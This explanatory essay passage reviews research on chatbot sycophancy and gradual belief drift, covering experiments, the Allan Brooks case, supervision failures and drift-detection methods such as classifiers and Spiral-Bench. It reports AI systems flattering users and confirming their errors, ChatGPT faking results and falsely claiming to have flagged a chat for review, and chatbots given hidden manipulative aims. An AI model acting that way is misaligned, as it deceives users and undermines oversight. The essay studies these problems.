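Their own proposal is existential drift, a gradual shift in what a person experiences as real and ordinary, which comes before any particular false belief. People normally keep a shared sense of reality because others see things from their own positions and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no position of its own and produces answers that fit the user's, yet talking to it can feel like talking to someone. The user therefore still feels part of a shared reality while slowly moving into a private one.

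Suppose Nora asks the chatbot about every unanswered message for a year. She might never come to believe anything delusional, and some of her suspicions might be correct. But she could stop experiencing them as guesses, and a friend's silence would look like rejection to her. A researcher who checks her statements one by one for false beliefs could miss this change. That is a good reason to take the idea of existential drift seriously, but it also makes drift much harder to measure than a belief someone states outright. Nielsen and Osler stress that drift needn't involve psychosis or delusions, so it could in principle affect people who would never appear in psychiatric records.

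## What controlled experiments show about ordinary users

A randomised experiment can estimate what people would have believed without a chatbot, because chance decides who talks to which chatbot, or to none. Chat logs from people who were harmed can't show this. The experiments described here recruited adults from the general public, and in most of them, each participant had one short conversation.

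### Advice about a personal conflict

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 US adults considered conflicts similar to Nora's doubts about her friend. (The comparison of chatbots with Reddit users described earlier comes from the same project.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from Reddit where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read one reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or sided with the Reddit readers. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

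Immediately afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how much the ratings differed between those who received endorsement and those who received disapproval.

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
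| Imagined conflict, reply said to be from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to ordinary use. People know more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's, and have usually formed an opinion already. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint with the same title that they asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, partly to avoid distressing anyone. The effect on a serious quarrel could be quite different.

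Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Nora's chatbot left out her friend's side in the same way.

Neither a warm tone nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating. Participants trusted an AI adviser less than a human one and rated its advice as worse, but this distrust didn't protect them. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed a chatbot's flattery became more sceptical, while others accepted or welcomed it. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them,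 but continued to spiral into delusion.

The main weakness of these experiments is that every figure in the table compares approval with disapproval. Suppose people start at 5 on the scale for how strongly they believe they were in the right. A one-point gap could mean that a disapproving chatbot lowered them to 4 while an approving one had no effect, or that approval raised them to 6 while disapproval had no effect. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Their results show that a chatbot's verdict matters, but we can't tell from them whether people would have been better off without its advice.

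### Political attitudes

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 participants for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the first in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In it, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with the model, which was given no special instructions for one group, told to validate participants' views for another, and told to challenge them for the third. A control group received no relevant advice and instead talked to the model about owning dogs and cats. Participants rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation.

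Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot, which the researchers had told to be sycophantic, made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

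The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 participants and models from three companies, separated the effect of the facts a sycophantic chatbot supplies from the effect of its validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots supplied facts, agreeing ones left people with more extreme attitudes than disagreeing ones did, but without facts the two had about the same effect on extremity. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

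This supports the mechanism in Chandra and colleagues' model, in which a bot misleads people by selecting which true reports to pass on. It also counts against the idea, raised earlier, that people treat a chatbot's paraphrase of their own words as new evidence. But most American adults have heard years of argument about gun control, and someone with a new suspicion about a friend may give more weight to agreement alone.

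Participants considered the validating chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased, and they preferred talking to the validating ones. People who can choose will therefore tend to avoid the chatbot that would moderate their views, thinking they are avoiding bias. The validating chatbots also raised people's opinions of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This is also a change of belief, and it could make people less willing to accept correction on any subject.

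### Guessing a rule about numbers

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) used a puzzle with a known answer, which makes it possible to measure whether people moved away from the truth. That is hard to measure in an experiment on advice, because nobody knows who was right in a private quarrel. The puzzle was adapted from a 1960 task by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to work out the rule that produced them. Most people guess a narrow rule, such as even numbers rising by two, and then test it with examples that fit, such as 8, 10, 12. In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, so those examples fit both rules and can't show which one is right.

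Batista and Griffiths first worked out what happens when a chatbot supplies such examples. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the first sequence and d₁ the next one. A participant names a rule with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot draws the next sequence from the rule she has named. She treats that sequence as independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Averaged over everything that might happen:

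E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

However long this continues, the average belief in each rule stays the same, but individual beliefs change. In an invented example, participants start out 60% sure that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and 40% sure that it is "any even numbers", which is the truth. One in five random sequences of even numbers rises by two, but a participant who names the narrow rule always receives a sequence that fits it. Each such sequence multiplies her odds on that rule by five, so her confidence rises from 60% to 88% and then to 97%.

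The first sequence rises by two for 68% of participants, made up of the 60% who named the narrow rule and a fifth of the 40% who named the true one. These participants are now 88% sure of the narrow rule. The other 32% have seen a sequence that rules it out. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 60% (0.68 × 88%), although no participant believes it to that degree any more. An impartial chatbot would draw its sequences from the true rule, so four out of five participants would see the narrow rule fail on the first sequence.

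Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned each of 557 people to one of five versions of GPT-5.1-Chat. Participants played three rounds with the chatbot, which took a median of about five minutes. In each round they named a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The table gives the results for four of the versions.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to third round |
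|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1-Chat without instructions behaved much like the version told to confirm people's guesses. It had little effect on confidence. The clearest contrast was with people who saw random sequences, who found the rule five times as often. More than 70% of them still failed, but they mostly learned that their first guess was wrong, unlike the others.

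The difference in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences was not significant. More people dropped out of the group with random sequences, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group with confirming ones. Even if a similar share left before naming a final rule, and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the random group would still have found the rule, so drop-out alone can't explain the gap between these two groups.

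The fifth version of the chatbot was told to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, but was told nothing about sequences. Of the people who used it, 11.8% found the rule, more than with the chatbot's default behaviour. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to be what held people back. The selection of evidence mattered more, as it did in the experiments on political attitudes. Batista and Griffiths suggest that a chatbot may treat a guess as a request to verify it and try to help by supplying an example that fits. If so, removing every compliment from a model's replies could leave this problem in place.

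The experiment also directly tested the conversation loop in the laboratory, since each guess shaped the next piece of evidence, which then shaped the next guess. But random sequences are a demanding comparison. A program can sample even numbers without bias, while nobody could have given Nora a random sample of facts about her friend. For most real questions, the practical alternative to a chatbot's advice is another source or no advice.

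### Advice compared with no advice

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports the broadest of these experiments, with 1,500 participants and about 10,000 conversations. Each participant did ten of thirty tasks from economics and related fields, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market, supporting a public policy, or deciding how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards giving the stranger little or a substantial amount. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chatbot before making their final choice.

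The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Yet people's choices moved away from their initial leanings. The gap in choices between people who had leaned one way and people who had leaned the other was 0.22 standard deviations smaller than among people without a chatbot. It narrowed significantly in 10 of the 30 tasks and widened significantly in one.

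Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Only 10.0% predicted that it would bring them together by as much as it did.

One possible explanation is that someone who had mostly thought of reasons for their own leaning may learn more from the opposing arguments than from the supporting ones. If supporting arguments outnumber opposing ones by 63%, about 38% of the arguments still go against the participant. Conlon and Schwardmann also find that the chatbot made answers more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations, in tasks that had a right answer.

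The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the participant's leaning. This version narrowed the gap less than the ordinary version did, but it didn't push people significantly further apart than using no chatbot did.

These results conflict less with the others than they first appear to. In all the experiments on attitudes and choices, people ended up closer to their original view after talking to a more sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a less sycophantic one. The experiments appear to differ on whether an ordinary chatbot is worse than none. Cheng and colleagues had no group that could answer this, and Rathje and colleagues found no significant increase in extremity from ordinary GPT-4o. So neither of the two experiments with a suitable control group found that an ordinary chatbot makes people's views more extreme.

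That is good news for many everyday questions, but it may not apply to Nora's. A chatbot can provide information about investing that most people don't have, and useful information can outweigh a biased selection, but it has no information about Nora's friend. Participants in the experiment also had little reason to defend their leaning, because they had formed it minutes earlier on a task the researchers gave them. But the narrowing was no weaker in moral or subjective tasks than in others, so the benefit can remain even when plain facts are scarce.

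Narrowing isn't always an improvement. In a task with no right answer, people who began with different priorities may make similar choices because the chatbot gave them all the same kinds of things to consider. Participants were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but a sycophantic chatbot could also make people feel that way.

The experiments also suggest that people like agreement more than criticism, but only up to a point. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat experiment, people were 13% more inclined to return to the endorsing chatbot than to the disapproving one. But Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic version of a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Current chatbots may already have reached the point where more flattery stops pleasing users. If so, training on approval would maintain a moderate level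 of sycophancy without steadily increasing it.

### Chatbots with a hidden aim

The chatbots in these experiments reacted to what people already thought, but a company could also instruct one to steer people toward a particular view or choice. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discuss it with GPT-4o for 5 to 10 turns. Participants were randomly assigned to one of six conditions. In four, GPT-4o was instructed to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim, which was either harmful, such as promoting risky investments, or beneficial to the user. In the other two, it had no hidden aim. In half of the six conditions, GPT-4o also received a profile of the participant that included details such as personality and values.

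Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Ratings moved by almost 16 points on average, but some rose and others fell, and the median change was near zero. Part of that movement is probably noise, since people rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so the average alone doesn't show that the hidden aims worked.

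Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether software could estimate how far each person's views had moved. They first tried existing tools for detecting manipulative or persuasive language. Of nine scores from these tools, only a general persuasiveness rating correlated significantly with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.137). The amount of manipulative language in a conversation is therefore a poor guide to how much it changed someone's view.

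They then gave four language models the transcript and the participant's first rating and asked them to predict the second rating. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best. Adding the participant's demographic details and personality scores noticeably helped only one model.

A correlation of 0.46 accounts for about a fifth of the variation between people. GPT-4o's predictions were off by 14.3 points on average. People changed by almost 16 points on average, so predicting no change for anyone would give an error of that size, and GPT-4o's error was only about a tenth smaller. The other three models did no better, or only slightly better, than predicting no change. Their predictions often showed which conversations moved people more, but not how far a given person had moved.

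A 2025 experiment by Sabour and colleagues, summarised by Shen and colleagues, gives clearer evidence that hidden aims matter. People who interacted with a chatbot that had hidden manipulative objectives shifted towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. A hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological tactics. A company could therefore influence its users without instructing its chatbot to use manipulative techniques.

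### The same method in both directions

A chatbot that challenges people can also benefit them. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Shen and colleagues cite this as evidence that the effect of AI advice can outlast the conversation. They also cite Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who found that language models tended to move political opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls, in which citizens receive balanced information about an issue and then discuss it.

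Both results complicate the case for preventing chatbots from changing beliefs. A conspiracy theorist who talks only to a chatbot designed not to change opinions would miss a correction that could last.

But the same method can also spread false beliefs. In January 2026, Costello, Pennycook and a larger group published a paper whose title states that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies. A year earlier, Valdemar Danry and colleagues had reported that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Language models seem to use largely the same skill to correct or create false beliefs, depending on their instructions.

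Persuasion of the kind seen in these experiments also needs a different remedy from sycophancy. More disagreement would help with a sycophantic chatbot, which goes along with whatever the user says, but a persuasive chatbot may already disagree with the user. Whether that disagreement helps depends on who is right and on what the developer has asked the chatbot to do. A developer who measured only how often a chatbot contradicts its users could mistake harmful persuasion for a solution to sycophancy.

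### Values and repeated conversations

Values are harder to study in controlled experiments than beliefs. Several of the outcomes measured are close to values. Giving money to a stranger expresses a view about generosity, and being willing to apologise expresses one about responsibility. Shen and colleagues asked some participants whether overworking can improve life outcomes. But someone who declines to apologise after one conversation may value apologies as much as before and just believe that none is due.

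In the live chat, the endorsing chatbot changed people's opinion of who was in the right, which alone could have made them less willing to repair the relationship. To test for a change in values, researchers would have to hold the facts fixed, for instance by asking the same people how they would respond in conflicts where they were plainly at fault. If the endorsing chatbot also made them less willing to apologise in those conflicts, a change of belief about their own conflict couldn't explain it.

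The experiments are also too short to show drift. Cheng, Rathje, Batista and Shen, each working with colleagues, took their main measurements right after the conversation, and Conlon and Schwardmann recorded each choice right after the advice. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the changes would last hours, days or weeks. Costello's work on conspiracy theories shows that a single conversation can have a lasting effect, at least when it contains a detailed challenge to a particular belief, but it doesn't show that the effects of mild agreement last.

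Even if each effect lasted, the effects of repeated conversations might not simply add up. If each conversation with a validating chatbot made a person's attitude 2.68 points more extreme, twenty would make it more than 50 points more extreme. The total could be smaller, because people are probably swayed less by arguments they have already heard, and they encounter opposing arguments between conversations. The effects could also reinforce one another, as in Nora's loop, and make the total larger.

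In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper, Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot studied how feedback loops between people and AI alter perceptual, emotional and social judgements. Cheng and colleagues cite the paper as showing that AI can entrench people's biases, and add that people tend to be unaware of AI's influence.

Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that people who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after advice than other participants did. This is some evidence against the idea that ordinary use gradually makes people more attached to their own opinions. But participants weren't assigned to use AI weekly, so those who did may have been more open to advice to begin with, or better at asking for it.

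## Drift in the judgement of a person doing research with an AI

People also work with chatbots on hard problems, such as finding a proof or debugging a program. They are then supposed to check the result, but can only check it against beliefs that the conversation may already have changed. Allan Brooks, the Canadian who helped recruit people for the study of chat logs, was in this position for almost three weeks.

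### From a question about pi to a supposed discovery

Brooks gave his chat history to Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times*. DT Next reprinted their 2025 investigation as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. Brooks was a 47-year-old corporate recruiter who hadn't finished high school. After watching a video about pi with his son, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He then said that the usual ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this incredibly insightful. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, thinks this reply marked ChatGPT's shift from fairly accurate answers to flattery.

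Milton (2026), in *Man vs. Machine*, dates the main steps that followed.

- On 6 May 2025, Brooks suggested that numbers might change over time. ChatGPT praised the idea and proposed that he write a manifesto.
- By the evening of 8 May, it had told him that the theory was worth patenting.
- Over the next week, it claimed that the theory had broken modern encryption.
- On 15 May, he sent warnings that it had drafted to the US National Security Agency, the Canadian police and others.
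- On 17 May, it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

At each step, Brooks took the previous one for granted. Warning the authorities would have been sensible if the theory really had broken encryption, but he couldn't test that claim himself because he didn't understand the code he was running. Hill and Freedman found that ChatGPT had first written real programs to attack encryption and then, when these made little progress, faked success. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom they asked about the theory, said it blurred precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words.

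### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks had doubts from the start. On the first night he asked whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy". A week later he asked whether it was stuck in a role-playing loop, and it assured him that it wasn't. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but the answers weren't independent, because ChatGPT produced each one from a conversation already full of its own praise for the theory.

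Brooks also turned to other people, but he relied on ChatGPT to interpret the evidence against its own claims. Friends to whom he sent screenshots found the idea exciting. His brother told him to snap out of it, but when Brooks reported this, ChatGPT explained at length why he wasn't having delusions of grandeur. Almost none of the experts he contacted replied, and ChatGPT told him this was because his findings were so serious.

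Brooks also consulted Google's chatbot, Gemini, twice. The first time, according to Milton, he asked leading questions, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern Einstein. On 24 May he opened a new chat and asked neutrally, as a hypothetical, how likely it was that someone who had developed such a theory was wrong. Gemini put the chance that the theory was real at close to zero. He then spent about half an hour passing messages between the two chatbots, until ChatGPT said that the discovery was fake.

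Switching models might not have been enough. When Hill and Freedman gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. The fresh conversation and the neutral question therefore probably mattered more than the choice of model, though newer models may respond differently.

Brooks's state of mind at the time is disputed. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and considered his cannabis use significant. His therapist, who first saw him in July, did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, which gives him a stake in how people tell the story, but the transcript doesn't depend on his memory.

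Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, later studied the whole transcript. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he was most disturbed by ChatGPT repeatedly telling Brooks, after the illusion broke, that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI. Adler knew ChatGPT had no ability to do this, yet he found the claims so convincing that he wondered whether the system had changed. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that it hadn't. His expertise didn't keep him from doubting himself, but unlike Brooks, he knew whom to ask and got an answer.

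Adler also ran OpenAI's detection software on a stretch of more than 200 messages. Milton reports that the software flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement and 91% for praising Brooks's uniqueness.

### Other supposed breakthroughs

Milton describes another Canadian, Joe Alary, whose chatbot convinced him that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. He spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment over five months. He learned that he had discovered nothing only after hiring programmers and sending them his files.

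*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a LessWrong post by eggsyntax, argues that people who believe they have made a breakthrough with a language model should test the idea, however confident they are. Most new scientific ideas are wrong, it says, and language models have fooled many more people than they have helped to a breakthrough. A chatbot's praise does little to change those odds. Suppose that one in 1,000 supposed breakthroughs is real, and that a chatbot praises all of the real ones and 90% of the others. Praise then raises the chance that an idea is real from one in 1,000 to about one in 900.

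A commenter on the post proposes a more demanding test. People should be able to understand the field's papers at a professional level, and should do the work of making their idea useful to other scientists. This would stop most false breakthroughs, but it takes years of training that Brooks didn't have, whereas asking a neutral question in a new chat took him minutes.

### Students debugging with a sycophantic assistant

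Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether sycophancy also misleads people who are merely inexperienced. They asked 24 undergraduates to improve two machine-learning programs, each with four planted errors. The students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on the student's misconceptions from another model that knew the planted errors. Only one chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic, and the other tended to correct the misconceptions.

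Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was not significantly different from no improvement. Students brought similar misconceptions to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often. But they spent 47.4% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot acting on unhelpful advice that confirmed a mistake, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

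The students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. Beliefs that had started out wrong improved significantly with the corrective chatbot but not with the sycophantic one. The number of statements students got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so they mainly affected how confident students were in the right answers.

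The students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 17 of the 24 noticed no difference in sycophancy. Some blamed their own questions for the worse results. One student, who had spent several turns debugging irrelevant code, said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

An ordinary chatbot would probably do less harm than the 44-point gap suggests, because the corrective chatbot had unusually good information about the student's misunderstanding and the sycophantic one was told to go along with that misunderstanding. The students also all came from one university. They worked for only a few minutes, so the experiment shows how a false lead can waste a session but can't show drift over weeks.

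In the pilot studies, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked only what was wrong with the code, because the question contained no belief to agree with. Bo and colleagues therefore encouraged students in the main experiment to state their own hypotheses. Someone who wants a second opinion is better off asking for it before revealing a guess.

### Why a shared error raises no alarm

Brooks and the students lacked the knowledge to check their chatbots' work. An experienced supervisor has more of that knowledge but can run into the same problem over a long project.

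1. The supervisor decides whether to accept the AI's work by comparing it with their own view of what is right.
2. The AI supplies much of the material that forms this view, such as explanations, summaries of earlier research and test results.
3. An error in that material can therefore enter both the work and the supervisor's view.
4. The work then matches what the supervisor expects, so nothing seems wrong.

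Supervision thus depends on judgement that the supervisor formed at least partly without the AI. Suppose that 10 of an AI's 100 results are wrong and that an independent supervisor catches 80% of the errors, rejecting eight and accepting two. Now suppose that the supervisor has come to share the assumption behind five of the errors, and so misses all five but still catches four of the other five. The supervisor now accepts six wrong results instead of two and rejects four instead of eight. Someone could easily take the drop in rejections as a sign that the AI had improved.

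The shared error can start with either the person or the AI. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, the students already held the misconceptions, and the sycophantic chatbot repeated them with supporting detail. But shared beliefs are harmless when they are true, and a supervisor who learns from a good AI may become a better judge. The argument shows only that agreement between the person and the AI is weak evidence when their beliefs come from the same source.

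The same problem can affect a supervisor's values. Wei Dai points out in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018) that machine-learning systems often fail in conditions unlike those of their training, or on adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit their weaknesses. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be immune, so even an AI aligned with people could corrupt their values unintentionally. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on this idea, quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that has passed safety tests on only a narrow range of inputs. On this view, a person's sound judgement about familiar questions is poor evidence of how they will judge the strange ones that AI research may raise.

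### Checks that don't depend on the conversation

An experiment can show that a supervisor and an AI are both wrong, because its result doesn't depend on what they believe. Someone else could have encrypted a message and asked Brooks to read it. One cryptography expert did send him puzzles to solve, but then stopped replying. Brooks relied instead on simulations that ChatGPT coded and explained, so the test wasn't independent of the AI that had made the claim.

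A supervisor also has to know which result matters. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment could see several scores for their program at any time, but those with the sycophantic chatbot still did poorly. The researchers deliberately didn't say which score to improve. In one task, the data had ten times as many people with low incomes as with high incomes, so a program that labelled everyone "low income" would be useless despite being about 91% accurate.

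Formal proof offers a stricter check in mathematics. A researcher writes the theorem and its proof in a computer language, and a program verifies every step. Brooks's theory would have had difficulty passing this check, since the program accepts only exact definitions. But the program doesn't check whether the formal theorem means what the researcher thinks it means. If the AI also translates the question into formal language, it can make a mistake in the translation, and the proof will still pass. A valid proof can also be useless. *LLM research*, an annotated reading list, summarises a 2026 paper in which Tao imagines AI helping to generate vast numbers of proofs that nobody reads or understands.

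Researchers can also write down, before they start, what result would make them give up an idea. Brooks might have decided on the first night to stop if the theory couldn't decrypt a stranger's message within a week. He would then have had a standard to apply when ChatGPT began explaining away the experts' silence. Before they began, the students wrote down their guesses about what was wrong, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. Criteria for failure are more useful, but they have limits in open-ended research, where people often learn that they asked the wrong question. A researcher can then revise the criteria, but should record the reason and show it to someone who hasn't been part of the exchange.

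The reviewer should ideally see the claim and the evidence first, without the conversation that led to them, as Brooks's experience with Gemini suggests. A reviewer who reads the whole transcript may absorb its assumptions, as Adler briefly did. The reviewer also needs enough knowledge to object and enough time to reply, and experts who receive many supposed breakthroughs have little time for that.

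If the reviewer consults the same AI as the researcher, the reviewer can make the same error. A commenter on the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* claims that a journal from a large publisher has started using AI to write referee reports. The claim is unverified, but the practice would make a referee's approval less independent than it looks.

### What is missing about expert researchers

None of this evidence measures how expert researchers' judgement changes over months of work with an AI. Brooks was an amateur, and Bo and colleagues chose novices because they are prone to misconceptions. Among these novices, knowing more about machine learning didn't predict who noticed the sycophancy, but they were all students early in their training. Those who used chatbots more often suffered less damage to their beliefs. Experts might do much better than amateurs or novices when working in their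 own fields, but no better in neighbouring ones.

Anthropic's *Vibe physics* describes how an expert physicist supervised Claude through a real research calculation. The physicist chose a project suited to a second-year graduate student. Projects at that level usually have established methods and a clear endpoint, which makes it easy for an adviser to spot mistakes. The physicist also knew the field long before the conversation began, and could check Claude's work against that independent knowledge. More advanced students choose their own direction, so an adviser has less to compare their work with. An AI working at that level would pose the same difficulty, and one physicist's account of an easier project can't show how well experts would handle it.

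To test whether an AI's background material weakens experts' ability to check its work, researchers could plant errors in the material. Half the experts would write down their own assessment of the problem before reading the material, and half would read it first. Everyone would then review a result based on the same errors. If the second group missed more of them, the experiment would show that the material had this effect.

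## How drift can be detected

Suppose Nora put the chance that her friend was avoiding her at 55% before she opened the chatbot, and at 85% a week later. The chatbot isn't necessarily responsible for the whole 30-point rise, because another week of silence would have made her more suspicious anyway. If she would have reached 65% on her own, the chatbot's effect is 20 points:

effect = belief with the AI − belief without the AI

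Both terms describe Nora at the end of the same week, but the second describes her as she would have been without the chatbot. Nobody can observe that, because she did use it. Carroll and colleagues had the same problem when they estimated natural preference shifts. Researchers can estimate the second term, or they can look for warning signs, which don't establish a cause.

### Estimating what the person would have believed

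The most direct way to estimate drift is to withhold the chatbot at random. A company randomly selects some users, removes their access to the chatbot or to a suspect feature for some weeks, and compares their beliefs with those of other users. Conlon and Schwardmann did this for single decisions. It is harder to do over several weeks, because people without the chatbot can open a competitor's. The result is also an average, so it can hide large changes in a few people. If 1% of users became 50 points more confident of a falsehood and nobody else changed, the average would move by half a point.

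Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to manipulate a chatbot's behaviour to see whether it causes delusions. But without such an experiment, even a reply that plainly encourages a delusion doesn't prove that the chatbot made it worse, since contradicting a delusion often doesn't help either. Their analysis of chat logs could test only whether the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later ones, which can also happen because of an outside cause, such as a week without sleep.

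Researchers can also ask people the same question every week to see whether a belief changed suddenly or gradually and whether the change lasted. Being asked repeatedly may affect the answers, though. Someone who rates her suspicion every Monday may think harder about it, or may repeat last week's number to seem consistent.

The easiest way to detect drift is to make a record before the exchange. The person writes down the belief, how sure they are and why, so nobody has to rely on memory later. Any later check has to use the same wording. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including weight-loss drugs, before and after they read Reddit comments. Half saw each statement in a reversed form. On two of the topics, people who saw the supportive wording reported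 more support at the start, but the wording did not significantly affect how much their views then changed.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised withholding | The average effect of the AI | Which individuals it changed |
| Repeated questions | When and how fast a belief moved | Why it moved, without a comparison group |
| Record made beforehand | That a particular person changed | Whether they would have changed anyway |

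Combining a randomised experiment with weekly questions works best for detecting drift. If both groups answer the same questions, any effect of the questions should largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

### Reading transcripts for a trend

Companies already hold the transcripts, so they can run a classifier on them without any extra effort from users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* uses 28 codes to classify messages. The team started with 53 and revised them over three rounds by looking at messages on which people and the language model disagreed. Each code has a description and up to 12 examples of messages that do or don't fit. The model scores each message against these. If a match requires a higher score, the model produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

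Mehta and colleagues report that the classifier found 80% of the messages that human raters had marked as a user endorsing a delusion, and that 67% of its flags for this code were correct. Role-play and euphemisms cause errors. The team behind the codebook also warns that its codes describe what happened in these logs and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

Reading Nora's messages one at a time isn't enough to detect the drift, because none of them is delusional, not even the request for help with ending the friendship. Over time, a guess became an assumption. A program that processes only the last few messages can't detect that change because it can't compare today's wording with last month's.

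Small influences can also accumulate. In Mehta and colleagues' model, the influence of a chatbot's delusional message on its own later messages halves about every two and a half chatbot turns. If the chatbot endorses the delusion on every turn, new influence arrives before the old has faded, and their estimated decay rate implies that the total builds up to about 4.2 times the influence of a single message. For the chatbot's influence on the user, which fades faster, the total is only about 1.7 times.

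A monitor could use the same idea by keeping a running score:

Sₜ = 0.76·Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

Here xₜ is 1 if the classifier flags the chatbot's latest message and 0 if it doesn't. A single flag raises the score from 0 to 1, while five in a row raise it to about 3.1. An alarm set at 3 would not go off for isolated flags, which are often mistakes, but would for a run of them. Mehta and colleagues built their model to study past conversations, and nobody has shown that such an alarm works in practice.

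### Spiral-Bench

A company can test whether a new model encourages drift before anyone uses it. Sam Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, released in 2025, does this with three language models. Kimi K2, an open model, plays a trusting and suggestible "seeker", the chatbot under test replies, and a judge model rates the replies for protective behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for risky behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The test consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The Decoder reported early safety scores of more than 86 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, and 22.4 for DeepSeek-R1-0528.

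*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) ran a similar test with shorter conversations, putting eight models through 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. All eight tended to go along with delusions more than they challenged them.

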